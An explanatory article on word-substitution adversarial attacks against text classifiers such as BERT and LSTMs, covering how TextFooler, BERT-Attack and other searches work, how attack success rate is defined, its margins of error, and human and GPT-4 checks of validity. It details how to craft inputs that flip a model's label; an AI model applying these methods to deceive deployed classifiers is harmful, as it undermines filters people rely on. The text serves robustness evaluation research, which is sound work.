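# What attack success rate measures in black-box text attacks, and how the size of the search space changes it

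## How a black-box text attack works

A text classifier is a program that assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed set. Some classifiers sort film reviews into positive and negative; others separate spam from ordinary mail, or toxic comments from harmless ones. An adversarial attack changes the wording of a text slightly so that the classifier gives the wrong label, although a human reader would still give the right one. Spammers were doing this to mail filters in the early 2000s, according to *TCAB* (Asthana, Xie and colleagues, 2022), and researchers now do it to test how robust a model is. An attack is black-box if the attacker can send texts to the model and read the output but cannot inspect the model's internals. The model under attack is called the target model, and a query is one text sent to it together with the output received.

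Researchers usually report the result as an attack success rate, the number of successful attacks divided by the number attempted. The convention in *What is an adversarial attack in NLP?*, an introductory page for the open-source attack library TextAttack, is to skip any text that the model already gets wrong, since there is no correct prediction to change. The rate depends on the target model, what the attacker was allowed to change, and how the attacker searched.

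*TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) shows a classifier built on the language model BERT that rates the film review "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% probability. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative, with a probability that rounds to 100%.

### What the attacker sees

For each text, the classifier computes a probability for every label. These class probabilities add up to 1, and the classifier predicts the label with the highest probability. For the original review, the probabilities are 0.99 for positive and 0.01 for negative.

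An attacker with soft-label access receives the probabilities, while one with hard-label access receives only the predicted label. If a trial substitution lowers the positive probability from 0.99 to 0.80, the soft-label attacker knows that the change helped and can build on it. The hard-label attacker sees "positive" before and after the substitution, and so cannot tell which of two failed attempts came closer to changing the label.

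Most well-known attacks need soft labels, which are the confidence scores a target returns with its predictions. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) and *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) both assume a target that returns these scores. The attack in *Generating Natural Language Attacks in a Hard Label Black Box Setting* (2020) doesn't need them. It starts with a heavily altered text and works back towards the original. To make the altered text, it picks 30% of the word positions at random and swaps in random synonyms until the label is wrong. It then restores original words one at a time for as long as the label stays wrong, and runs a genetic algorithm on the result.

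Papers use the term "black-box" inconsistently, so it doesn't establish what access an attack needs. Asthana and colleagues classify the attack by Alzantot's group as "gray box" and the one by Jin's group as "black box", though both rely on the same confidence scores and both groups call their own attack black-box. Readers therefore need to check what the attacker receives.

### The four parts of an attack

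Morris and colleagues build every attack in their library from a goal function, a transformation, a set of constraints and a search method. *Searching for a Search Method* (Yoo, Morris and colleagues, 2020) uses the same four-part division, and the survey *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing* (2021) extends it.

The goal function decides whether a changed text counts as a success. An untargeted goal accepts any wrong label, while a targeted goal requires a particular one. With only two labels, the goals are the same, and the attack succeeds if the model labels the review negative. The goal function also scores unsuccessful texts, and the search uses these scores to move toward a success. Yoo and colleagues use one minus the probability of the correct label as the score, so the original review scores 0.01 and a version the model rates 0.60 positive would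 score 0.40.

The transformation produces changed texts without checking their quality. In a word-substitution attack, it takes one word and returns a candidate set, the replacements that the attack may try. The candidate set for "perfect" might contain "spotless", "flawless", "ideal" and "complete". Other transformations delete words, swap neighbouring characters or replace a character with a look-alike from another alphabet.

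Constraints are the rules that a changed text must satisfy. Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, sort them into four kinds, which are easy to see on the review:

- Semantics: "Dreadful performance by the actor" fails, because it means something else.
- Grammaticality: "Perfect perform by the actor" fails.
- Overlap, a limit on how many characters or words differ: "P3rfekt perf0rmanze by the akt0r" fails.
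- Non-suspicion: "Perfect performance by yon actor" keeps the meaning and the grammar, but anyone reading film reviews would wonder who had been at it.

No program checks meaning directly, so attacks use proxies, most commonly the distance between embeddings. An embedding represents a word or sentence as a list of numbers (a vector), arranged so that similar items get similar vectors. Cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, is 1 when they point the same way and falls as the angle grows. The attacker is free to choose the minimum similarity and rejects anything that scores below it. Attacks differ widely in the minimum they use.

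Transformation and constraints together fix the search space, which is every changed version of one input that the attack could in principle use. Yoo and colleagues write it as

S(x) = { T(x) : C_j(x, T(x)) holds for every j from 1 to m },

where x is the original text, T(x) a transformed version of it, and C_1 to C_m are the constraints. The number of versions multiplies with each additional word, so trying them all is hopeless on texts of ordinary length. The search method decides which versions to try, and in what order.

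### TextFooler step by step

Jin and colleagues introduced TextFooler, which ranks the words by importance and then replaces them one by one, starting with the most important. BERT-Attack and several other attacks share this basic structure.

The ranking works by deletion. Write F_Y(X) for the probability that the target model assigns to the correct label Y on the text X, and X∖w for the text without the word w. If the predicted label survives the deletion, the importance of w is the drop in probability:

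I(w) = F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w).

If the deletion alone flips the label to some other label Z, the attack adds the amount by which the probability of Z rose:

I(w) = [F_Y(X) − F_Y(X∖w)] + [F_Z(X∖w) − F_Z(X)].

Suppose the model gives the full review a 0.99 probability of being positive, and "Performance by the actor" 0.70. Then "perfect" has an importance of 0.29. If deleting "actor" only lowers the probability to 0.95, "actor" scores 0.04, and the attack tries it later. If deleting "perfect" instead lowered positive to 0.30 and raised negative to 0.70, its score would be the drop in positive plus the rise in negative, or 0.69 + 0.69 = 1.38. The attack therefore tends to start with words whose deletion flips the label.

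After ranking the words, the attack removes stop words such as "by" and "the" from the list, because replacing them tends to break the grammar. That leaves "perfect", "performance" and "actor".

For the top word, TextFooler then collects up to 50 near neighbours in a word embedding, each with a cosine similarity to the original word above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both settings by experiment, noting that a larger number or a lower threshold would give more varied candidates but preserve meaning less well. However, Morris and colleagues, who re-examined the attack, report TextFooler's threshold as 0.5. If a paper names TextFooler without giving a threshold, readers therefore can't be sure which candidates the attack considered.

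Two filters follow. The first keeps only candidates with the same part of speech as the original word, so it would remove the noun "perfection". The second puts each remaining candidate into the sentence and compares the sentences before and after using the Universal Sentence Encoder, a model that turns a sentence into a vector. It removes candidates that fall below a preset similarity. The paper is inconsistent about this comparison. Its prose describes comparing the new sentence with the original, while its pseudocode compares it with the text as altered so far. The two methods are equivalent for a one-word change, but over ten changes the pseudocode is more lenient, because each change can pass while the text drifts far from the original.

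The attack queries the target model only after this filtering, once for each surviving candidate. If any candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one whose sentence is most similar to the original and stops. In the review, "spotless" flipped the label, so no other word had to change. If no candidate flips the label, the attack finds the one that gives the correct label the lowest probability, keeps it if that probability is lower than the current text's, and moves on to the next word in the ranking. The attack fails on this input if it reaches the end of the ranking and the label is still correct.

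TextFooler changes each word at most once and never revises a substitution, even if a different one would have combined better with a later change. A failed attack therefore shows only that this one path through the search space did not work. The space may still contain a version of the text that fools the model.

### BERT-Attack and where candidates come from

*BERT-ATTACK* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) keeps the two stages but changes how each works. It ranks the words by covering each one with a mask, a placeholder for an unknown word, instead of deleting it, and measuring how far the model's raw score for the correct label falls. It can then replace only a set percentage of the most important words.

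The larger change is in how BERT-Attack chooses candidates. BERT is a masked language model, which means it learns by predicting hidden words from the words around them. BERT-Attack runs the whole sentence through BERT once, with no words hidden, and takes the K most probable words at each position as candidates, where K is a setting of the attack. Keeping the original word visible keeps the predictions closer to its meaning. If "perfect" were hidden before "performance by the actor", "terrible" would fit the gap just as fluently. BERT splits rare words into fragments, so for these the attack forms combinations of predicted fragments, uses the language model to rank them by how natural they are, and keeps the best K.

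A word's neighbours in an embedding are the same in every sentence, whereas BERT's predictions depend on the context. Using context helps fluency but does less to preserve meaning, because a masked language model does not distinguish synonyms from antonyms. When Li and colleagues attack sentiment classifiers, they have to remove antonyms with a synonym dictionary, and they concede that antonyms and unrelated words still sometimes get through.

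Attacks that draw candidates from the same source can also apply very different constraints. In Morris and colleagues' library, the version of BERT-Attack draws up to 48 candidates per word from BERT and requires a sentence similarity of only 0.2. BAE, another attack from 2020, draws up to 50 from BERT and requires about 0.94.

Apart from language models, the word-substitution attacks draw on three main sources:

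- Counter-fitted embeddings are word vectors that their makers adjusted afterwards to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. In ordinary embeddings "good" and "bad" can sit close together, because people use them in the same places. TextFooler and the attack of Alzantot and colleagues both use the adjusted kind.
- WordNet is a lexical database of English that lists synonyms. The entries are reliable, but there are few per word, and for many proper nouns there are none.
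- HowNet annotates over a hundred thousand English and Chinese words with about 2,000 sememes, the smallest units of meaning. Zang, Qi and colleagues (2019), in *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization*, let one word replace another if a sense of the first carries the same sememes as a sense of the second.

Zang and colleagues argue for HowNet as a compromise. WordNet supplies too few candidates. An attacker can get as many as they like from an embedding or a language model by relaxing the threshold, but some of them will be poor.

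### Search methods

TextFooler and BERT-Attack both use greedy search with word importance ranking, which ranks the words once at the start and then tries to replace them in that order. Some ranking methods need more queries than deletion or masking. For example, PWWS, an attack from 2019, also considers how much the best available replacement for each word would help the attack.

At every step, plain greedy search tries all candidates at all positions, keeps the single best change, and repeats this on the new text. Because it follows no fixed order, it can change a promising word that an initial ranking would have placed low, but it needs more queries than a search that follows the ranking.

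Beam search keeps the b best texts at each step, where b is the beam width, and tries further substitutions on each of them. This helps because a text that ranks second after one substitution can lead to the best text after two. When b is 1, beam search is the same as greedy search.

A genetic algorithm keeps a population of altered texts (60 in the attack by Alzantot and colleagues). In each round, it picks pairs of texts, favouring those closest to the wrong label, and builds a "child" from each pair by taking each word at random from one parent or the other. It then substitutes one more word in each child. The algorithm runs for at most 20 rounds.

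Particle swarm optimization also maintains a population of versions of the text, called particles. In Zang and colleagues' adaptation, a particle moves by copying words from the best version it has reached so far and from the best version any particle has reached, with occasional random substitutions. The particles explore around their own best versions at first and later gather around the shared best version.

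All these attacks date from 2018 to 2020, and their targets were mostly classifiers built on BERT or on LSTMs, an older type of neural network. They still matter because researchers used them for the controlled measurements, holding some parts of an attack fixed while varying another. The table lists these parts, largely as Morris and colleagues catalogue them. All five attacks in their library also leave stop words unchanged.

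| Attack | Source of candidates | Further constraints | Search method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues | Counter-fitted embedding | Word similarity, language-model score, share of words changed | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | WordNet | None listed | Greedy with word ranking |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embedding | Word similarity, part of speech, sentence similarity | Greedy with word ranking |
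| Swarm attack of Zang and colleagues | HowNet, same part of speech | None listed | Particle swarm |
| BERT-Attack | Masked language model | Sentence similarity, number of words changed | Greedy with word ranking |

Any two of these attacks differ in at least two of the last three columns, so a gap between their published success rates is not enough to show that the search method caused it.

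## Computing the rate and its margin of error

Two published success rates are comparable only if both papers counted the same kinds of input. Sorting the inputs by what happened to them helps to check this.

An attack skips texts that the model already gets wrong, and either succeeds or fails on each of the others. TextAttack stores skipped, successful and failed attacks as separate kinds of result. An attack counted as successful may still have changed the meaning of the text.

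TextAttack's introductory page describes a run of DeepWordBug, an attack that makes small spelling changes, against an LSTM on 200 film reviews. The LSTM got 43 reviews wrong before any changes were made, so the attack skipped them. It succeeded on 128 of the other 157 and failed on 29.

clean accuracy = (succeeded + failed) / all inputs = 157/200 = 78.5%

after-attack accuracy = failed / all inputs = 29/200 = 14.5%

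attack success rate = succeeded / (succeeded + failed) = 128/157 = 81.5%

Dividing after-attack accuracy by clean accuracy cancels the total and leaves failed / (succeeded + failed), the share of attempts that failed. All other attempts succeeded, so

attack success rate = 1 − after-attack accuracy / clean accuracy.

### Three rates from one run

Jin and colleagues ran TextFooler against BERT on 1,000 film reviews, and the model's accuracy fell from 86.0% to 11.5%. They report no success rate for this run, only the two accuracies, and treat a wider gap between them as a more successful attack.

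The counts follow from the accuracies. BERT classified 860 reviews correctly at first, so the attack skipped the other 140. BERT still classified 115 correctly afterwards, so the attack failed on 115 and succeeded on 745. Papers could turn these counts into three different percentages and might call any of them the "attack success rate".

| Figure | Calculation | TextFooler on BERT | An attack that never works | An attack that always works |
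|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | succeeded / correctly classified inputs | 745/860 = 86.6% | 0% | 100% |
| Accuracy drop | succeeded / all inputs | 745/1,000 = 74.5% | 0% | 86.0% |
| Final error rate | (succeeded + skipped) / all inputs | 885/1,000 = 88.5% | 14.0% | 100% |

The last two columns show the flaws in the alternative measures. The accuracy drop cannot exceed the clean accuracy, so even a perfect attack on this model would score only 86.0%. The final error rate includes the 140 mistakes that the model made without the attack, so an attack that did nothing would score 14.0%.

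The success rate is always at least as high as the accuracy drop and at most as high as the final error rate. The gaps between the three depend mostly on clean accuracy. On Yelp reviews, where BERT's accuracy fell from 97.0% to 6.6%, the accuracy drop is 90.4 percentage points, the success rate 93.2% and the final error rate 93.4%. The gaps are wider for a model with lower clean accuracy. Jin and colleagues also attacked a convolutional network on the film reviews, and its accuracy fell from 78.0% to 2.8%, a drop of 75.2 percentage points but a success rate of 96.4%.

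### Which definition a paper uses

Like TextAttack, *Defense of Word-level Adversarial Attacks via Random Substitution Encoding* (2020) divides by the number of inputs that the model classified correctly before the attack. So does *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021), with the stated aim of keeping clean accuracy from confounding the results.

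A paper's definition of success rate doesn't always match its numbers. *TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) defines the rate as the original accuracy minus the after-attack accuracy. For a convolutional network whose accuracy fell from 78% to 18.9%, that difference is 59.1 percentage points, but the paper reports a success rate of 75.8%, which equals 1 − 18.9/78. Its tables therefore use the ordinary success rate, which divides the drop in accuracy by the original accuracy.

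The most common wording for the denominator is also the vaguest, because it leaves unclear whether a text that the model already gets wrong counts as an attempt. An entry in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*, which lists outside contributions without endorsing them, divides successful attacks by "Total Number of Adversarial Attempts". *Searching for an Effective Defender* (2021), a benchmark of defences, divides by "all texts attempted".

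*Robust Lottery Tickets for Pre-trained Language Models* (Zheng, Bao and colleagues, 2022) uses almost the same wording, but it prints enough figures to show which definition it uses. Its ordinary BERT model has a clean accuracy of 94.1% on long film reviews and an after-attack accuracy of 7.8% under BERT-Attack. These figures give an accuracy drop of 86.3 points, a success rate of 91.7% and a final error rate of 92.2%, and the table prints 91.7%. Most of the table fits the same formula to within a tenth or two of a point, but a few cells don't. One model has a clean accuracy of 93.1% and an after-attack accuracy of 8.4%, which implies a success rate of 91.0%, yet the table has 91.9%. This looks like a slip, since no other definition gives 91.9% either.

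Sometimes the success rate depends on how someone used the software. OpenAttack, another open-source attack library, divides successes by the number of inputs the user passes in, and its evaluation code doesn't remove misclassified ones. For all 1,000 reviews from the TextFooler run, the rate would be 88.5% if the attack returned a text for each of the 140 that the model had already misclassified, and 74.5% if it returned nothing for them. Removing those 140 first would give 86.6%. *GenFighter* (2024), a paper on a defence, reports attacks run with OpenAttack and defines the rate by "total attempted texts", so a reader can't tell from the definition alone which of these applies.

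Other papers describe the success rate as whatever is left after subtracting an accuracy from 100%. That works for one kind of accuracy and fails for another. HEART's *Evaluation Metrics*, the documentation of a toolkit for testing image models, separates the two:

- Robust accuracy covers all samples after the attack. In the TextFooler run it is 115/1,000, or 11.5%, the same as after-attack accuracy.
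- Adversarial accuracy covers only the samples that the model first got right. Here it is 115/860, or 13.4%.

The success rate, 86.6%, is 100% minus the adversarial accuracy. The final error rate, 88.5%, is 100% minus the robust accuracy. The page on metrics doesn't define a success rate.

Li and colleagues call the success rate the "counter-part" of after-attack accuracy but give no formula. Read literally, "counter-part" could mean the final error rate. Their main table lists only accuracies, so it has no success rate to check this reading against. On long film reviews, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.9% to 11.4%, which is a success rate of 87.5% and a final error rate of 88.6%.

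*Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) defines "Adversarial Accuracy" as 100 minus the success rate. If the attack skipped misclassified inputs, this is accuracy among attempted inputs only, which would be 13.4% in the TextFooler run. Comparing that figure with another paper's after-attack accuracy of 11.5% would make the defended model look about two points better than it is.

### Recovering one figure from another

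Any two of the three standard figures give the third. A reader who has the clean accuracy and the success rate can use

after-attack accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − success rate).

In TextAttack's example, the original accuracy is 78.5% and the attack success rate is 81.5%, so 78.5% × (1 − 0.815) reproduces the reported accuracy under attack, 14.5%. If a paper prints all three figures, readers can use the same arithmetic to tell which definition of success rate it used, as they can with Saxena's tables.

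Working back to clean accuracy is less reliable because it means dividing by the share of attacks that failed, which can be very small. TextFooler reduced an LSTM's accuracy on long film reviews from 89.8% to 0.3%, a success rate of 99.7%. Calculating clean accuracy from only the 0.3% and the 99.7% gives 0.3/0.3, or 100%, instead of 89.8%. Because both figures are rounded, the true value could be anywhere from about 71% to 100%.

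The identity also requires both accuracies to come from the same inputs. Papers often measure clean accuracy on a whole test set, as *GenFighter* does, and many attack only a sample. The two can differ a lot. Jin and colleagues list an accuracy of 99.9% for an LSTM that detects fake news on the standard test set, but 94.0% on the 1,000 articles they attacked. With an after-attack accuracy of 16.4%, the success rate is 82.6% if the calculation uses the attacked sample and 83.6% if it uses the full set. (The test set holds about 2,000 articles, so a model that was right on 99.9% of them could not have made 60 mistakes on 1,000 of the same articles. One of the two figures must describe something else.)

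Taking the clean accuracy from another paper is even riskier. Saxena attacked the models that Jin and colleagues released, using the same 1,000 reviews, but the two papers report different clean accuracies for BERT, 90.4% and 86.0%. With Saxena's after-attack accuracy of 42.3%, the success rate is 53.2% using the first figure and 50.8% using the second.

The skipped inputs also have to stay misclassified. The source code of HEART (2024) computes robust accuracy by comparing every final prediction with the true label. If an attack also ran on misclassified inputs and pushed one of them to the correct label, the code would count it as correct, which would raise robust accuracy even though the attack hadn't failed on any more inputs.

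When a paper reports only a success rate, readers can sometimes infer the denominator from the decimals. Yoo and colleagues attacked 500 film reviews and list no clean accuracies beside their success rates. All 60 of their film-review rates are multiples of 0.2%, which is consistent with a denominator of 500 for both target models, even though the two models probably had different clean accuracies. The highest rate against their LSTM is 89.0%. LSTMs had clean accuracies of around 80% on these reviews in the work of Jin and colleagues and in TextAttack's example, and a model with similar accuracy could not lose 89.0 percentage points. The most likely explanation is that each attack ran on 500 reviews that the model had classified correctly, but these rates can't be converted to after-attack accuracies without the clean accuracies.

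### The margin of error

Jin and colleagues drew their 1,000 inputs at random, and another draw would have given a slightly different rate. A 95% confidence interval estimates how much the sample matters. If researchers drew many samples and computed an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the rate for the whole population of such reviews. For a success rate p from n attempts, the usual approximation is

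p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 745/860 = 0.866 and n = 860, the standard error is 0.0116 and the margin of error is 0.0227, so the interval runs from 84.4% to 88.9%. The correct n is 860 rather than 1,000 because the attack was not run on the other 140.

Smaller runs have much wider margins. TextAttack's 128 successes in 157 attempts give an interval from 75.5% to 87.6%, or about six percentage points either way. Halving the margin takes four times as many inputs.

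The approximation breaks down near 0% and 100%. TextFooler succeeded on all 892 of the long reviews that the convolutional network had classified correctly, so the formula gives a margin of zero, which wrongly implies that the attack can never fail. The Wilson interval, a standard alternative, handles this case better and puts the lower end at 99.6%. For the 745 successes in 860 attempts, the Wilson interval runs from 84.2% to 88.7%, which is nearly the same as the approximation gives.

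The interval accounts only for chance variation in which inputs were sampled, not for changes in the dataset, the similarity threshold or the definition of the rate. In the TextFooler run, the sampling margin is plus or minus 2.3 percentage points, while the rates under different definitions differ by up to 14 points.

### Comparing two attacks on the same inputs

Suppose a new attack, B, runs on the same 860 reviews and succeeds on 765, or 89.0%. Its interval is 86.9% to 91.0%, which overlaps TextFooler's. A test that treats the two results as separate samples gives a p-value of about 0.14. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if the attacks were equally good. Researchers usually call a result significant when the p-value is below 0.05.

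But the samples aren't separate. If the 860 reviews happen to include many easy ones, both rates go up together, and this shared luck says nothing about which attack is better. A paired test removes it by looking at each review's outcome under both attacks. These counts are invented to show how it works:

| | B succeeds | B fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler succeeds | 735 | 10 | 745 |
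| TextFooler fails | 30 | 85 | 115 |
| Total | 765 | 95 | 860 |

The 735 reviews that both attacks broke and the 85 that neither broke don't help to separate them. Only the other 40 do. If the attacks were equally good, each of these 40 would be like a coin toss, and about 20 should go each way. McNemar's test measures how far the actual split is from even:

(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 10.

Values above 3.84 are significant at the 5% level, and a value of 10 has a p-value of about 0.002. This is strong evidence that B is better, even though the intervals overlap.

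The same two success rates can also come with much weaker evidence of a difference. Suppose B alone succeeded on 100 reviews and TextFooler alone on 80. The totals would still be 765 and 745, but the statistic would be 20²/180 = 2.2, with a p-value of about 0.14. A paired test therefore needs the outcome for every input, and both attacks must attempt the same inputs. They do when they share a target model, but two target models will usually misclassify different texts, which complicates any comparison between them.

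Several differences in success rate in Yoo and colleagues' benchmark are too small to be meaningful. With BERT as the target and replacements from a word embedding, beam search with a width of 4 succeeded on 21.4% of the film reviews. Beam search with a width of 8, the genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization each succeeded on 21.8%. On 500 reviews, these rates correspond to 107 and 109 successes, a difference of two reviews.

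The published totals are enough to rule out a significant difference here. The evidence for the method with the higher rate would be strongest if it broke the same 107 reviews as the other method and two more. If the methods were equally effective, each of those two reviews would be equally likely to be broken by either method alone, so the same method would break both half the time. The p-value would therefore be 0.5, and any other overlap would make it higher. For a paired test to reach the 5% level, two attacks must differ by at least six successes, which is 1.2 points on 500 inputs, and six is enough only if the worse attack never succeeds where the better one fails.

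Yoo and colleagues note that the genetic algorithm beat the wider beam search in only one of 15 settings. That win was on film reviews, by 39.0% to 38.6%, a difference of two reviews. Two of its losses, also on film reviews, were by a single review each. The rest of the table may well support their low opinion of the genetic algorithm, but the margins in these three settings are too small to count for or against it.

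### Randomised search and seeds

Greedy search and beam search are deterministic, so rerunning them on the same model and inputs gives the same successes. The genetic algorithm and particle swarm optimization make random choices, so an attack on the same review can succeed with one seed (the number that starts the random number generator) and fail with another.

Suppose a randomised attack always succeeds on 100 of 500 reviews, never succeeds on 380, and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20. It averages 110 successes, or 22.0%, and most runs will produce between 106 and 114, or 21.2% to 22.8%. It could easily finish two reviews ahead of a deterministic attack with a similar rate in one run and two behind in the next. Yoo and colleagues report only one rate for each randomised method, which is another reason not to draw conclusions from the difference between 21.4% and 21.8%.

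Researchers can account for an attack's randomness by running the whole attack with several seeds and reporting the average success rate and its spread. But five runs on 500 reviews still cover only 500 reviews, so pooling them as 2,500 independent attempts would make the interval far too narrow. A better method is to average each review's outcomes over the seeds, then repeatedly resample the reviews to see how much the overall rate varies.

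Reporting only the best seed inflates the rate, as does counting a review as broken if any of the runs broke it. In the example, five runs would break about 119 reviews, or 23.9%, because nearly all of the 20 uncertain ones would break at least once. That figure is legitimate for an attacker who can run the attack five times, but it isn't comparable with the rate from one run.

Training also involves chance, so a paper about a defence needs to repeat the training even if the attack is deterministic. Zheng and colleagues average all their results over five trials with different seeds, but their main table gives the averages without the spread. On a news-topic dataset, two of the defences they compare have after-attack accuracies of 10.8% and 11.1% under BERT-Attack, and a reader can't tell whether that gap is larger than the usual difference between two trials of the same defence.

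## Deciding whether an attack really succeeded

One review in the TextFooler run against BERT complains that the way a director portrays modern women "is just unthinkable". TextFooler replaced "unthinkable" with "imaginable", which changed BERT's prediction from negative to positive and counted as a success. But the replacement also removed the complaint, so "positive" is a fair label for the new sentence, and BERT was arguably right both times.

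The swap passed every filter. Both words are adjectives, and their vectors were close enough to clear the word threshold, although counter-fitting should have pushed antonyms apart. Twelve of the thirteen words stayed the same, which helps keep the sentence similarity high.

A valid adversarial example is a changed text that fools the model but that people would still give the original label. Keeping the label is usually easier than keeping the meaning. "Perfect performance by the director" and "Perfect performance by the actor" mean different things, but both are positive. Occasionally a change keeps the meaning but alters the correct label. Morris and colleagues give the example of changing "why" to "wherefore" in text for an imagined classifier that separates modern from Early Modern English. Asthana and colleagues asked crowd workers only about the label, and note that checks of the whole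 meaning often find far fewer acceptable outputs. A validity figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the evaluators were asked.

### Ratings of meaning, grammar and suspicion

Morris and colleagues examined outputs already counted as successes from two attacks, TextFooler against BERT and the genetic attack of Alzantot and colleagues against an LSTM. For each attack and dataset, they drew 100 outputs at random and collected ten ratings of each from paid online workers. The workers saw the original and altered text side by side, with the differences highlighted, and rated their agreement that the changes "preserve the original meaning" from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

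The proposed minimum was an average of 4, which corresponds to "agree". TextFooler's outputs averaged 3.28 and the genetic attack's 2.70.

The wording of the question affects how people judge an attack. Earlier studies often asked how similar the two texts were, and people tend to call texts similar if they share most of their words, even when one contradicts the other. They would probably give a high similarity rating to two texts that differ only in using "unthinkable" or "imaginable".

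The averages also have limits. On a typical output, only about five of the ten workers chose the most common answer. The two attacks faced different target models, so the gap between 3.28 and 2.70 isn't due only to the attacks. An average also doesn't show what share of outputs are valid, because a score near 3 could come from outputs that all change the meaning slightly or from a mix of perfect synonyms and complete reversals.

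To check grammar, the group ran LanguageTool, a rule-based proofreading program, on every successful output and its original. It found more errors in the altered text for 50% of TextFooler's outputs and 32% of the genetic attack's. TextFooler's figure was 28.3% on one-sentence film reviews but 61.2% on Yelp reviews, which are longer and give the attack more chances to introduce an error. Some of the errors are ones people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural ("a grates, lanky flick"), which rose from 20 cases to 294 across 3,115 outputs. A grammar error alone doesn't make an output invalid, since a reader can usually still tell whether the reviewer liked the film.

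The last check was whether the altered texts looked suspicious. Workers read film reviews one at a time, half of them originals and half TextFooler outputs, and judged whether a computer had altered each one. They were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. They missed 43% of the altered reviews and wrongly flagged 18.6% of the originals.

### Turning ratings into thresholds

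Morris and colleagues then used human ratings to choose stricter similarity thresholds, in two steps. First they showed workers pairs of words and asked whether replacing one with the other generally preserves a sentence's meaning. They plotted the average answer against each pair's cosine similarity and, from this, chose a minimum of 0.9 for words.

With that fixed, they ran the attack with the minimum sentence similarity at 0.95, 0.96, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, and collected ten ratings for each of 100 outputs per setting. At 0.98, the workers agreed on average that the meaning was preserved, so they used 0.98 as the sentence threshold. The adjusted attack also rejected any substitution that introduced a grammar error.

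Average ratings rose to 4.06 on long film reviews, 3.94 on Yelp and 4.18 on short film reviews, and workers' accuracy at spotting altered texts fell to 58.8%. The success rate fell by more than 70 percentage points on every dataset.

The 0.98 threshold was set for a BERT-based sentence encoder and may not carry over to attacks that use a different one. TextFooler, for example, uses the Universal Sentence Encoder, which can score the same pair of sentences differently. A threshold of 0.98 on another encoder is strict, but these ratings don't support it. An average rating of 4 also doesn't guarantee that any particular output is valid.

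### Correcting the rate for invalid successes

If people check a random sample of an attack's successes and find the share that are valid, the correction is a multiplication:

valid success rate = reported success rate × share of successes that are valid.

If, for illustration, 60% of TextFooler's 745 successes on the film reviews were valid, about 447 would remain, and the rate would fall from 86.6% to 447/860, or about 52%. In practice, the valid share would be estimated from a sample. A sample of 200 successes would give a margin of error of about seven percentage points either way, so the corrected rate could be anywhere from 46% to 58%. That range leaves out the uncertainty from which reviews were chosen for the test.

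Zang and colleagues measured this share for three attacks, each run against an LSTM and BERT, on single sentences from film reviews. For each pairing of attack and model, they sampled 200 outputs, had three workers label each one positive or negative, and took the majority label. The share that kept the original label ranged from 65.5% to 74.5%, and none of the differences they tested between the three attacks was significant. The workers matched the dataset's label on only 90.0% of unaltered sentences, so the attacks didn't cause all of the mismatches.

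They also loosened the settings that control the genetic attack's candidates, for example by considering 20 neighbours of each word instead of 8. The reported success rate went up and validity went down. The last column below is their product.

| Target and settings | Reported success rate | Share valid | Valid success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, original | 67.7% | 65.5% | 44.3% |
| LSTM, looser | 90.3% | 59.5% | 53.7% |
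| BERT, original | 66.2% | 74.5% | 49.3% |
| BERT, looser | 83.5% | 56.5% | 47.2% |

Against BERT, a 17-point gain became a two-point loss. With 200 outputs per row, the loss could easily be chance, but there is no sign of the improvement that the reported rates suggest.

High validity doesn't make an attack useful if the attack rarely succeeds. *A Constraint-Enforcing Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (2024) trains a paraphrasing model to attack a classifier of financial news. In a small human check, the trained model kept the correct label in 59% of cases and the best competing attack in 50%. The untrained paraphraser kept it every time, but succeeded only about an eighth as often as the trained model. The trained model therefore produces between four and five valid successes for each one from the untrained model (8 × 0.59 ≈ 4.7).

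The lowest figure comes from a 2024 competition to fool classifiers that assess credibility. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* (2024) describes an entry that scored well on automatic similarity, but human scorers judged that only 11% of its outputs kept their meaning. The automatic measure splits a long text into sentences and averages their similarities, so one false sentence barely lowers the score. A person reading the whole text notices that "a professional athlete" has become "a professional maid". When the entrants read a subset of the outputs, they found false information in about half and other changes of meaning in another 10%. That total of roughly 60% is well below the 89% that the official scorers rejected, so the result probably depends partly on how strict the reader is.

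Valid adversarial examples may still be common. In *Contrasting Human- and Machine-Generated Word-Level Adversarial Examples for Text Classification* (2021), people rewrote film reviews word by word under strict instructions to keep them valid, and they changed the classifier's prediction in about half the cases. Programs may produce so many invalid texts because their similarity measures are poor, rather than because valid ones don't exist.

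### Language models as validity judges

Human checks are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use large language models instead. In *Evaluating the Validity of Word-level Adversarial Attacks with Large Language Models*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) had both people and GPT-4 judge which of the successful adversarial texts from five attacks kept the original meaning. The table gives each attack's success rate before and after removing the texts that did not. A2T is a 2021 attack with several similarity constraints, and the last row shows a faster version of the genetic attack.

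| Attack | Reported | After human check | After GPT-4 check |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 99.6% | 11.7% | 13.3% |
| TextFooler | 98.8% | 17.8% | 20.0% |
| PWWS | 87.6% | 29.0% | 29.1% |
| A2T | 80.1% | 45.2% | 39.7% |
| Faster genetic attack | 94.3% | 28.8% | 35.3% |

The attack with the highest reported rate has the lowest rate after the check, and the one with the lowest reported rate has the highest. BAE draws its candidates from BERT, so antonyms can easily get in. (The abstract's figure of "87.9% invalid adversarial examples" is BAE's drop in percentage points. The share of its successes that failed the human check is 88.3%.)

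The automatic similarity scores showed almost no sign of a problem. All five attacks averaged between 94.7 and 96.0 out of 100 on BERTScore, which compares two texts using BERT's word vectors.

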